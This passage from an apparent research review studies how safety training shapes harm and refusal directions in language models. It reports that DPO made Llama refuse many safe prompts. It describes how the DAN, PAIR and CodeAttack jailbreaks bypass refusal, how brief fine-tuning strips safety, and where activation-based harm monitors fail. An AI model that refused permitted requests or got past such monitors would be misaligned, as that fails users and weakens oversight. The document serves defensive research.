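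The gap between the two classes' angles to the readout vector shrank early, narrowing by 70% in the first 10 of 63 training steps, when the model still preferred sound advice in at least 92% of pairs. It is unclear whether a reversal requires this shrinkage. When Puri and Prakash applied DPO to the Llama chat model with the same harmful pairs, the angle between the classes grew from 19° to more than 50°. Yet the share of pairs in which the model assigned the harmful response a higher probability rose from 24.8% to about 70%.

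Scores on an ordinary benchmark would have been only a weak warning. The Llama reward models' overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by about 5 points from 83.8%. Their safety accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training.

The study didn't train a chat model against a reversed reward model, so the effect on safety gains is an inference. A model's outputs can also differ from its preferences. The Llama model that came to favour the harmful responses after DPO training gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at open-ended questions.

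### Safer, but less willing to answer

Even with better labels, safety training can make a model refuse more safe prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on a public set of safety preferences. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 6.7%, but the model also refused 48.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 10.9%.

This would happen if the model learned to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. Such a rule separates the training pairs as well as a more precise one would, unless the data includes harmless requests with similar wording. Pan and colleagues found a related pattern in their trained model, which came to rely on jailbreak phrases such as "Imagine". However, the DPO result doesn't prove that the labels were sound, because Chua and colleagues didn't check whether the preference data rewarded excessive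 refusal. The side effect was also much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where wrongful refusals rose from 9.1% to 16.5%.

### The same refusals, different internals

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily they can be made to stop refusing. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced such pairs in *DANGERLENS* from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on safe responses to 1,000 prompts, and the other on harmful responses to the same prompts before giving it the same safety training. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to preference training.

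Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The researchers then trained both on the harmful responses to the same 1,000 prompts and measured how often they complied. The second copy's earlier training had already included these responses, so it may partly have been relearning specific answers. The figures are averages over three training runs.

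| Model size | Harmful examples | Safety training only | Harmful training, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 0.5 billion | 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The models with earlier harmful training lost their safety faster at first, although the difference at 7 billion parameters was smaller than the spread between runs. By 1,000 examples, the gap at 4 billion parameters had disappeared.

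Yang and colleagues used a *Jacobian lens* to look for an internal difference before this retraining. The lens estimates how an activation in an intermediate layer would affect the model's output and translates that activation into a list of likely words. The researchers took the top 20 words at four points in each response, and a separate language model counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it in the context of the request. In one refusal by the 4-billion-parameter model, the lists included "phishing", and the same word appeared in the model's answer after it was retrained on 200 harmful examples. The researchers picked this case after seeing the later answer, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence that the lists predict behaviour.

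The models with earlier harmful training had slightly more of these words, averaging 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 more per list from the smallest model to the largest, or about one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. In a check on one run per model size with a simpler lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were final ones, the difference disappeared in the smallest model and was smaller in the others.

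We don't yet know whether these internal differences predict later loss of safety. The models with more harmful words also lost their safety faster, but the earlier harmful training could have caused both. The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest gap on both measures, which suggests a relationship, but three model sizes are far too few to establish one. Yang and colleagues describe a regression that would test for it across eight kinds of harm and nine training runs, using separate prompts for the internal and behavioural measurements, but they don't report the result.

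The remaining finding is still useful for safety evaluation. Models that refuse equally often may differ in how durable their refusals are, and a model's training history can matter even after later training has hidden its effects.

### Training harm and refusal to act together

If a model recognises harm without refusing, an obvious repair is to strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to do this. Following Zhao and colleagues, they measured harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the chat template. They also added a harm direction and a refusal direction for responses, using activations averaged over the first 32 response tokens.

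In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions for requests peaks around layer 12 and falls through layers 20 to 28. Near layer 27, the harm direction for requests still roughly matches the one for responses, and likewise for refusal, but harm and refusal are almost perpendicular to each other. Chua and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks at this layer:

- **DAN**, which asks the model to play a character without rules, left the harm signal high but suppressed refusal.
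- **PAIR**, which uses another model to reword the request, suppressed the harm signal but raised refusal.
- **CodeAttack**, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both.

DAN is the only clear case of a model representing a request as harmful but not refusing it. PAIR succeeded even though the refusal signal rose, which is hard to explain if jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal.

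Once the model began to answer, both signals were high for DAN and PAIR. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. This may be right, but a direction fitted to harmful responses could also detect their vocabulary. The researchers also measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which made them more likely to find a strong signal.

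HARC trains a small set of added weights with a loss on the harm and refusal scores. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between a request's activation and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the equivalent for refusal. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

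where $m$ is the score that both should reach on harmful requests. If $m$ were 0.5, a harmful request with a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. The same losses apply to responses. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The method applies these losses in two to four layers where harm and refusal are most distinct, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps as the model changes. Training raised the cosine between the harm and refusal directions in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama) and in the layers after them, but hardly changed it in earlier layers.

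Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six baselines, including the untouched model. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train the model to change how it represents harmful text, while CAST adds a refusal direction at run time when it detects a harmful request. Each cell gives the average success rate of four jailbreaks, then the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
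|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 43.0% / 10.9% | 63.2% / 9.1% |
| SFT | 15.7% / 23.9% | 25.7% / 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% / 48.8% | 32.4% / 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% / 11.3% | 50.9% / 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% / 87.8% | 1.9% / 100% |
| CAST | 35.5% / 28.3% | 58.9% / 12.6% |
| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% | 13.3% / 2.6% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% / 10.0% | 26.0% / 5.7% |

HARC has the best combination of robustness and willingness to answer, though it doesn't give the lowest attack success in either model. Average scores on five capability benchmarks stayed at the original level. Adding DPO helped Llama but made Qwen easier to attack.

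Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC's safety gain by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the change, which also helps preserve the model's other abilities.

CodeAttack remained fairly effective, with its success rate falling only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to its activations being nearly perpendicular to both directions, which they say leaves the loss with almost no gradient there. But the gradient of the cosine between an activation $h$ and a direction, taken with respect to $h$, has length $\sin\theta / \|h\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it is greatest when they are perpendicular. More likely, training on other harmful requests didn't generalise to requests hidden in code.

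HARC's success is consistent with the mismatch between harm and refusal having caused the original weakness, but doesn't establish it. DAN, the clearest example of the mismatch, isn't among the four jailbreaks in the main comparison. PAIR is, and HARC cut its success in Llama from 47% to 6%, but PAIR had suppressed the harm signal for the request. Since HARC's loss raises the harm score as well as the refusal score, it may have worked against PAIR by helping the model recognise harm.

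The loss also has no term that makes refusal depend on harm. It raises the harm and refusal scores on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, so a model could satisfy it by linking each score separately to some third cue. The SFT baseline used the same data as HARC but lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, and that omission could explain much of the difference in wrongful refusals. Circuit Breakers, which doesn't try to couple harm and refusal, came close to HARC's robustness in Llama.

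Ablating the harm direction could test the causal claim more directly. If HARC has tied refusal to the harm signal, the ablation should reduce refusals much more in the HARC model than in the original model.

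## How to measure the match

Young's linear model predicts that training on a principle makes a model safer if the responses that score well along that principle's direction also tend to be safer. To test this, researchers would have to measure the directions for many principles, train a model on each, and check whether better matches gave larger safety gains. No published study appears to have done so.

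*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring this match. It used DPO to train adapters (small sets of added weights) on reversed preferences. Adapters trained on reversed harmlessness labels gave harmful answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% for reversed helpfulness labels and 11.2% for normal training. A classifier that used the geometry of the weights flagged both kinds of reversed adapter as abnormal, so an unusual internal change is not enough to predict harm. However, the study compared a few training objectives, not the directions of many principles.

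### A direct test

The test needs an open-weight model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

1. **Sample responses.** Give the model prompts meant to provoke harmful output, and sample several responses to each. Record the activations at one middle layer, averaged over the tokens of each response. Divide the prompts into three sets.
2. **Label harm independently.** Ask people, or a model with no other role in the test, to label each response as harmful or safe without seeing the principles.
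3. **Fit a harm direction.** In the first set, pair harmful and safe responses to the same prompt, and fit a logistic regression to the differences in their activations. Reverse the result to get a safety direction $s$.
4. **Fit the principle directions.** In the second set, have the model judge pairs of responses by one principle at a time, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. Fit a logistic regression to the differences again, with the verdicts as labels. This gives a direction $v_c$ for each principle $c$.
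5. **Compute the match.** In the third set, calculate both the cosine between $v_c$ and $s$ and the covariance-weighted product below.
6. **Train one model per principle.** Use DPO with the same pairs and settings each time, so that only the labels differ. Measure the safety gain and wrongful refusals on new requests.
7. **Compare.** Correlate each measure of match with the safety gains across principles.

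The covariance-weighted product is

$$M_c = v_c^{\top}\,\Sigma\, s$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations among responses to the same prompt, as in Young's gain formula. With 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, but there is no need to estimate them. $M_c$ is also the covariance between two scores, one along $v_c$ and one along $s$, so it is enough to score each response twice.

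Preference training compares responses to the same prompt, so the covariance has to be calculated within each prompt. Suppose two responses to one prompt have principle scores of 1 and 3 and safety scores of 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt have principle scores of 6 and 8 and safety scores of 7 and 6. Pooling all four gives a covariance of +5.75, because the responses to the second prompt score higher on both measures. Within each prompt, the response with the higher principle score has the lower safety score, and the covariance is −0.5.

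The result also depends on which prompts are used. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation among harmless prompts. If responses to ordinary requests follow the same pattern, they will hardly vary along $s$, and we can learn little from their covariance about how training affects responses to harmful requests.

A difference of means would give a different direction from logistic regression. If the judge's verdicts follow $v_c$ and the activations are roughly normally distributed, the average difference between preferred and dispreferred responses points along $\Sigma v_c$. In the earlier example of a judge that rewards practical detail, regression would recover (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with safety, while the mean difference would point along (−0.6, 2.3), which has a cosine of −0.25. The mean difference already includes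 the covariance, so multiplying it by $\Sigma$ would count the covariance twice.

Regression is difficult here because the activations have far more dimensions than there are examples. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports the same problem with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a direction by inverting an estimated covariance matrix. Blending that estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix made it stable. Without this step, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by up to 27 points when data was scarce. Logistic regression needs a comparable penalty on large weights. The penalty needs to have the same strength for every principle because it also affects the length of $v_c$ and therefore $M_c$.

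The independent harm labels also provide a measure of how accurate each principle's verdicts are. This accuracy is the baseline, and the directions have to predict safety gains better than it does.

### How large a cosine chance can produce

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or roughly 0.016, so about 95% of random cosines lie between −0.03 and 0.03.

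That figure assumes random directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but activations vary much more along some axes than others. If the noise in a fitted principle direction has the same covariance as the activations, the spread of its cosine with a fixed harm direction is roughly the square root of the harm direction's share of the total variance. If every axis has an equal share, the spread is again 1/64. If the harm direction has 1% of the variance, the spread is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.15 would not be unusual by chance.

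A shuffled baseline avoids these assumptions. Each run randomly reverses some verdicts, refits the principle direction and recomputes both measures of match. A real match should lie well outside the range produced by several hundred runs. It should also exceed the match for an unrelated protective principle, such as one about privacy, because that principle may also favour general restraint.

A cosine can be clearly above chance and still be small. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS and calls them nearly perpendicular. In an isotropic space with 4,096 dimensions, 0.16 would be about ten standard deviations from zero. But only 2.6% of each direction's squared length lies along the other.

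If a principle selects several directions instead of one, the chance level rises. The typical overlap between a random direction and a $k$-dimensional subspace is $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.035 for five dimensions out of 4,096.

### How many principles the test needs

The number of principles limits the last step more than the number of prompts does, because each principle contributes only one point to the correlation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$, the required number is about

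$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

For $r = 0.5$, artanh $r$ is 0.549, so the test needs about 29 principles and 29 trained models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 of each. With 29 principles, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73.

The formula assumes that the principles are independent. In *C3AI*, the verdicts of 185 principles fell into only six clusters, so 29 variations on harmlessness would provide much less information than 29 independent principles. The set should include some principles unrelated to harm and a few that favour harm. But one or two principles that favour harm could produce a high correlation by themselves, so researchers should also report the correlation without them.

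Noise in the safety gains makes the correlation harder to detect. If random variation between training runs were as large as the real differences between principles, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, and the test would need about 60 principles.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured this kind of variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran the same safety training twice from each of 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the order of the examples. The base models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models complied with jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

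Researchers should train the models for all the principles from the same base model, so that differences between base models don't hide differences between principles. Training two or three copies per principle would show how much the gains vary by chance. A result from one base model may not hold for another, so ideally researchers would repeat the whole comparison with other base models. They should also use many kinds of jailbreak, because the most effective one can differ between models. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety examples, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

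The model that scores the responses can add further error. In an audit of 383 responses to jailbreaks, the refusal classifier WildGuard labelled 54.9% as compliant, while humans labelled 29.7% as compliant. If the classifier overstated compliance by the same factor for every model, the correlation would not change. But if it labelled cautious, partial answers as compliant, it would understate the gain from principles that encourage such answers.

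### Measures taken from preference pairs

Two existing methods compare activations within preference pairs. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses these activations to estimate how much safer the preferred response is. It starts with a model that follows instructions but has no safeguards, and collects the model's harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. For each question, it subtracts the activation at the last token of the harmful answer from the activation at the last token of a safe one. The safety direction is the average of these differences, scaled to length 1.

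For any preference pair, LEGEND then measures how far the difference between the two responses extends along this direction. It sorts the results into ten equally filled bins and turns each bin into a margin $m$ between 0.1 and 1. The margin changes the loss for training a reward model to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - m\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards for the preferred and dispreferred responses. If the preferred response leads by 1, the loss is 0.34 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The reward model therefore has to separate the responses further when LEGEND estimates a large difference in safety.

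Feng and colleagues report about 2% higher accuracy for the reward models and a win rate about 10% higher for harmless responses chosen with them. These gains show that the margins are useful, but they don't establish that the direction measures safety in general. The safe answers used to define the direction came from refusal templates such as "I cannot answer that", so it may partly measure refusal and could give a helpful safe answer a smaller margin than a curt refusal. Binning also obscures pairs in which the dispreferred response is safer. The measured difference for these pairs should be negative, but even the lowest bin has a positive margin.

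*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of difference to choose training data. It represents each preference pair by the average activation of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If many pairs have similar differences, training on all of them adds little. The method finds the main axes of these differences in the largest of several datasets, then adds axes specific to the other datasets. It selects pairs whose differences are large and varied along these axes.

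This selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs. In Llama-3.2-3B, DPO on these pairs raised resistance to four attacks from 74.6% to 96.6%. Training on the full data gave 97.7%, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 81.1%. Variety mattered more than length, as the success rate of one attack rose from 2.9% to 21.4% when Zhang and colleagues selected pairs by length alone.

DOG-DPO measures coverage, not match. It squares each difference's component along the main axes, so a pair gets the same main-axis features whether it prefers the safe response or the harmful one. A dataset with all its labels reversed could therefore appear to have equally good coverage. Xiao and Aranguri's probe for the OLMo 2 data kept the sign, which let them find the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance.

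### Harm or wording

A match between two directions means little if either direction represents the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that probes for malicious requests can learn phrasing instead of harm, and that ordinary held-out tests don't reveal this. One way to check is to train a text classifier on the same examples and see whether adding the activations improves its predictions.

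*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested activation-based detectors on 15 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On familiar kinds of prompt, the detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, but a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. A harder test used 2,248 reworded requests. Some harmful requests included slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics, and some harmless ones contained alarming words, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay.

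The table gives medians over the 15 models. Latent Guard is the filter that Zhao and colleagues built from harm scores. The last column gives the share of harmful requests each detector catches when it wrongly flags the same share of harmless requests as the model refuses, about 4.5%.

| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
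| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 2,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-counting classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 100 | 0.78 | 44% |
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |

The sentence-embedding classifier uses a small separate model to turn text into a vector. It did about as well as the linear probe, so most of what the probe learned about harm was available from the text alone. The probe did better in all 15 models on requests with persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

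The equivalent control for the direct test would repeat every step with sentence embeddings in place of the activations. If the embeddings predicted safety gains equally well, the test would show that the principles' verdicts correlate with safety, but not that the model's own representations explain the gains.

The last token of a request is a particularly strong cue. Chang and colleagues found that it explained how requests scored along a harm direction in 71 of 75 runs. The activation at a token keeps information about the token itself, so a direction fitted at the last token can pick up differences in final punctuation, such as those between AdvBench and Alpaca. This is a problem for harm directions taken from the end of the instruction, including those of Zhao and colleagues, unless the harmful and harmless requests have similar endings.

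Researchers can control for this by giving every request the same ending or comparing only requests that end in the same token. Averaging over all the tokens of a response, as in the direct test, reduces the last token's influence. LEGEND uses only the last token, and many of its safe answers may end in the same words.

Topic is another cue to control for. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Schwarz in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to 0.59–0.69 when each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

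### Judgment or planned refusal

A detector that passes these controls could still be measuring the model's intention to refuse, since harm and refusal usually occur together. Mishra and colleagues separated the two with requests on which models disagree.

Take two models, A and B, and only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's refusals on these requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the equivalent for B. The test statistic is

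$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both models' scores reflect only how harmful a request looks, and rank the requests identically. If the scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.8, their AUROC for B's refusals must be 0.2, because B refuses exactly the requests that A answers. The statistic is then 0. If each model's scores instead follow its own refusals, with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7, the statistic is 0.5.

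On 1,048 prompts from sources outside the training data, Latent Guard's median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the chat template. The probability that the model's reply begins with a refusal phrase gave 0.45, a reference point for a signal of planned refusal. The result supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions and extends it to many more models.

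A value near zero doesn't prove that a score measures harm. All the models could encode an upcoming refusal partly in the same way, and that shared part would cancel out. A classifier that doesn't use activations also gets a value of exactly 0.

The direct test has the same problem with responses. If most safe responses are refusals, the safety direction will largely be a refusal direction, and any principle that favours refusing will appear to match it. The sample should include safe answers that help with part of the request, and harmful answers that begin with an apology. Researchers could also fit the safety direction using only responses that don't refuse and check whether the ranking of the principles changes.

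### Detection at equal false alarms

A detector can catch more harmful requests just by flagging more requests of every kind, so two detectors can be compared fairly only if they raise the same number of false alarms. Mishra and colleagues used the model's own refusals as the standard.

At the end of the instruction, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused, and better probes only matched the model's refusals. At the end of the template, Latent Guard caught more, but it mostly tracked whether the model was going to refuse. Across 38 detectors, every one that clearly beat the model's refusals was strongly associated with the model's own decisions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors they tested is a better, independent check on the model.

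The advantage at the end of the template may also be smaller than it looks. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the apparent advantage could therefore come from missed refusals.

Llama Guard's strong result seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that it missed nearly all harmful requests that used persuasive arguments. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that it missed them because of its threshold. At the normal threshold, Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests that it flagged in plain form, but it still ranked them well above harmless requests.

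The conclusion that internal detectors do no better than refusals depends on the mix of requests. Models refused only 5% of the harmful requests with persuasive arguments, and most internal detectors caught more than that. Models refused 65% of the harmful requests with only surface changes, and most detectors at the end of the instruction caught fewer than that. The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a typical model, only about 24 harmless requests determined the threshold. The critique is strong evidence against using Latent Guard as a general-purpose filter, but weaker evidence that models represent no more about harm than their refusals show.

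A threshold set on familiar data can produce more false alarms than intended on other data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* compared probes with text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, close to a specialised text monitor's 0.996. But a threshold meant to give this probe a 1% false-alarm rate gave 3.9% on the test data.

### Decodable or causal

A direction can pass every detection test without affecting what the model does. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, steering with directions from probes barely changed the success rates of two jailbreaks, which were 40.9% and 28.9% with steering and 41.1% and 28.8% without it. The detection and steering experiments used different models, so they don't show that the same direction could detect harm but not change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) comes closer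 to showing this in vision-language models. It reports directions that detected harmful combinations of images and text almost perfectly, but removing them either left refusals intact or made the model incoherent.

A direction without much causal effect can still be useful for monitoring. Blocking finished responses that probes flagged reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks against a 14-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 4.2%. That model had gone through DPO and then lost much of its safety in further training on harmless data.

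For the direct test, two ablations would help establish that the directions affect the model's behaviour. The first removes the principle direction while the model judges new pairs. If the model uses that direction, its verdicts should become less consistent with the principle, while its verdicts on unrelated principles should change less. The second removes the safety direction from the preference-trained model. If training worked through that direction, harmful output should rise more than it does under the same ablation in the model that has not had preference training. Both ablations need comparisons with random directions that change the activations by a similar amount, and a check that the text remains coherent.

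A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model may encode the same information along other directions. Shah and colleagues removed the directions their harm probes used, and could still train new probes that worked almost as well.

| Measure | What it shows | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the principle and safety directions | Whether the two directions agree when all dimensions count equally | Uneven variance, shared restraint, directions fitted by different methods |
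| Covariance of principle and safety scores within each prompt | The sign and rough size of the safety gain from a small amount of training | Pooling across prompts, the wrong kind of prompt, a large training step |
| LEGEND's margin | How far a pair differs along a direction from refusals to harmful answers | Safe answers that don't refuse, shared final tokens, reversed labels |
| DOG-DPO's pair directions | How varied a set of preference pairs is | Reversed labels, large differences unrelated to safety |
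| AUROC of a harm probe | Whether harm can be predicted from activations | Phrasing, topic, the last token, planned refusal |
| Comparison with a text classifier | Whether activations add anything to the text | A weak text classifier, unequal training data |
| Disagreement between models | Whether a harm score follows the model's own refusals | A plan to refuse that all the models share, mislabelled refusals |
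| Harmful requests caught at equal false alarms | Whether a detector improves on the model's own refusals | The mix of requests, too few harmless examples, missed refusals |
| Steering and ablation | Whether a direction affects behaviour | Incoherent text, backup directions, changes that are too large |
| Correlation between match and safety gain across principles | Whether a better match predicts safer models | Too few or too similar principles, one extreme principle, differences in label accuracy |
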